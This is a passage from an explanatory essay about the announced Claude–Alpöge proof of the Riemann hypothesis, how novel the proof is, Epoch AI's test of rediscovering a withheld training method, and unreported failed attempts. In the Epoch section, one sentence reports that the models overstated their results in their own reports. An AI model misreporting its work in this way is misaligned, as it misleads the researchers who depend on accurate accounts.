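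The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1970 for a version of the hypothesis about polynomials instead of whole numbers. The method bounds the number of points by building a polynomial that has each point as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repetitions, so if each point is a root ten times, there are at most 100 points.

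The method needs a way to make roots repeat. This is straightforward with polynomials, because a repeated root is also a root of the derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the proof instead uses theta lifts, an established technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different set of symmetries. Each lift stands in for one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

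Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had Claude work on combining two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified setting, then guided it to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there "Claude far outpaced me", he wrote, and he mentions tens of contributions as surprising as the length of the chain. He admitted having little mastery of some of the theory that the last part depends on.

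According to this account, a person chose the direction and the model found most of the detailed route, so R3 holds for many of Claude's steps but not for the plan as a whole. The account is one participant's recollection, written within days by an employee of the company that makes Claude. But Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, so he had little reason to play down his own part.

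His timeline begins on 6 October with a Stepanov-style argument that OpenAI published that day, so one of the known ingredients was an AI result only six weeks old. Under D1, the reasoner already knew every link, but here the set of known links grew during the work.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, lists Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory as ingredients alongside the theta lifts. Both belong to established parts of number theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide that includes a census of the published results the Lean proof uses. Such a census can show how much the proof relies on earlier results, but not that the rest of it contains nothing new.

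In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps fell in 12 fields, more than any other proof's, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and his program guessed the fields partly from file names. Still, the result agrees with what Tao and others have said about AI proofs in general.

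Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. The breadth of a finished proof is poor evidence for this comparison, because the proof shows the approach that worked but not how many others the model tried. Alpöge also describes following an analogy rather than testing every possibility.

### Does the proof contain a new concept?

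In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October he said that AI could not yet make progress on it. He was wrong about AI, but his earlier remark has held up well, because the proof seems to make the kind of connection he described.

The August essay held up less well. It called AI weak at building "any deep and sustained new theory", which combines a claim about sustained argument with one about new concepts. An argument of 17 million lines was certainly sustained. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which is still enormous. The phrase "low-hanging fruit" no longer fits either. But the claim that AI had not produced a new conceptual framework still holds for now.

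Closer study may change this view. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't identify which of this proof's thousands of definitions matter. Mathematicians usually recognise a new concept only after they have used it for other things, and most have hardly begun to read this proof. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. If chains of theta lifts turn out to be useful elsewhere, people may come to treat them as a theory in their own right.

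History also gives a reason not to make too much of the distinction. André Weil had to build new foundations for algebraic geometry to prove the polynomial version of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s. Stepanov later proved important cases of the same theorem with far simpler tools, but that did not make the theorem less of an achievement. New theory is one way to make a hard problem manageable, and it is often most valuable for the other problems it later helps solve. Weil's foundations have been useful far beyond this theorem, so it is reasonable to object that the AI proofs lack that kind of contribution.

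### Hiding a discovery from the model

Another way to test whether a model can make discoveries is to withhold a known one from it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though Epoch spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. The models also overstated these results in their own reports.

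Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't count as rediscovery. They still did not fully solve the task, so having the idea was evidently not enough to make it work. The older models may therefore have been held back partly by the difficulty of putting a good idea into practice, rather than only by the difficulty of finding one.

This was one method and one kind of research, but it contrasts sharply with mathematics, where the Riemann hypothesis was solved six weeks after Epoch published its results. One likely reason is that a program can check a proof with little compute, whereas a model inventing a training method has to run experiments, and a small improvement may be noise or disappear at a larger scale.

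### A model that has never heard of Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious version of the test, in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Much of the material already existed by then. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces had been in print since 1868, and Einstein had begun to link gravity with acceleration in 1907. But the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time was new. A model that reached it would have produced a new concept, which none of the AI proofs has clearly done.

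Researchers at the University of Zurich have built one such family of models, Ranke-4B, with training text that stops at dates such as 1913 and 1929. They made the models to study history, not to rediscover physics. The models also have only 4 billion parameters, so a failure to rediscover physics wouldn't mean much, since small models often can't join facts that large ones join easily.

A bigger model would need more text than survives from that period, or a way to learn more from the text that does. The developers would also have to remove every later preface, footnote and misdated scan, because a single one could reveal the answer. The question could reveal it too, since someone who asks the model to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit by rethinking gravity has already made a good part of the selection Einstein had to make. So an impressive success might be hard to interpret,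 and a failure might be even harder to interpret.

### The attempts nobody hears about

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the failed attempts. A total such as 377 results means little without the number of problems the model attempted.

Some teams do report how many problems they attempted as well as how many they solved. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each success cost roughly $12,000. Anthropic's account of the 650 failed ideas is useful for the same reason. A correct proof that nobody had found before is new however many other attempts failed, but these figures do count against the impression that a model can solve any open problem it is given.

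Results on Erdős problems could overstate language models' mathematical ability even if every failure were reported. The problems come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have suited language models better than other areas have. They also vary greatly in difficulty, and some had probably received little serious attention before models attempted them.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best answer to this worry. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people could previously ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. They can't ask that about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the sign to watch for. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

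Mathematicians don't publish most of their failures either. Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, told Quanta Magazine that he and others had spent decades failing to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros. Nobody knows how many years of work went into each human proof, so human and AI success rates can't be compared fairly.

Selection may also partly explain the lack of new theories from AI. A named conjecture has a definite answer, so a company can announce that its model has settled it and a computer can check the proof. A new framework that settles no famous question offers neither advantage, and it may take years to find out whether it is any good. If a model had produced one in 2026, it could easily have gone unnoticed among thousands of pages of machine-written mathematics. Developers can also easily reward a model for a correct proof, but they have no obvious way to reward it for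 a promising concept.
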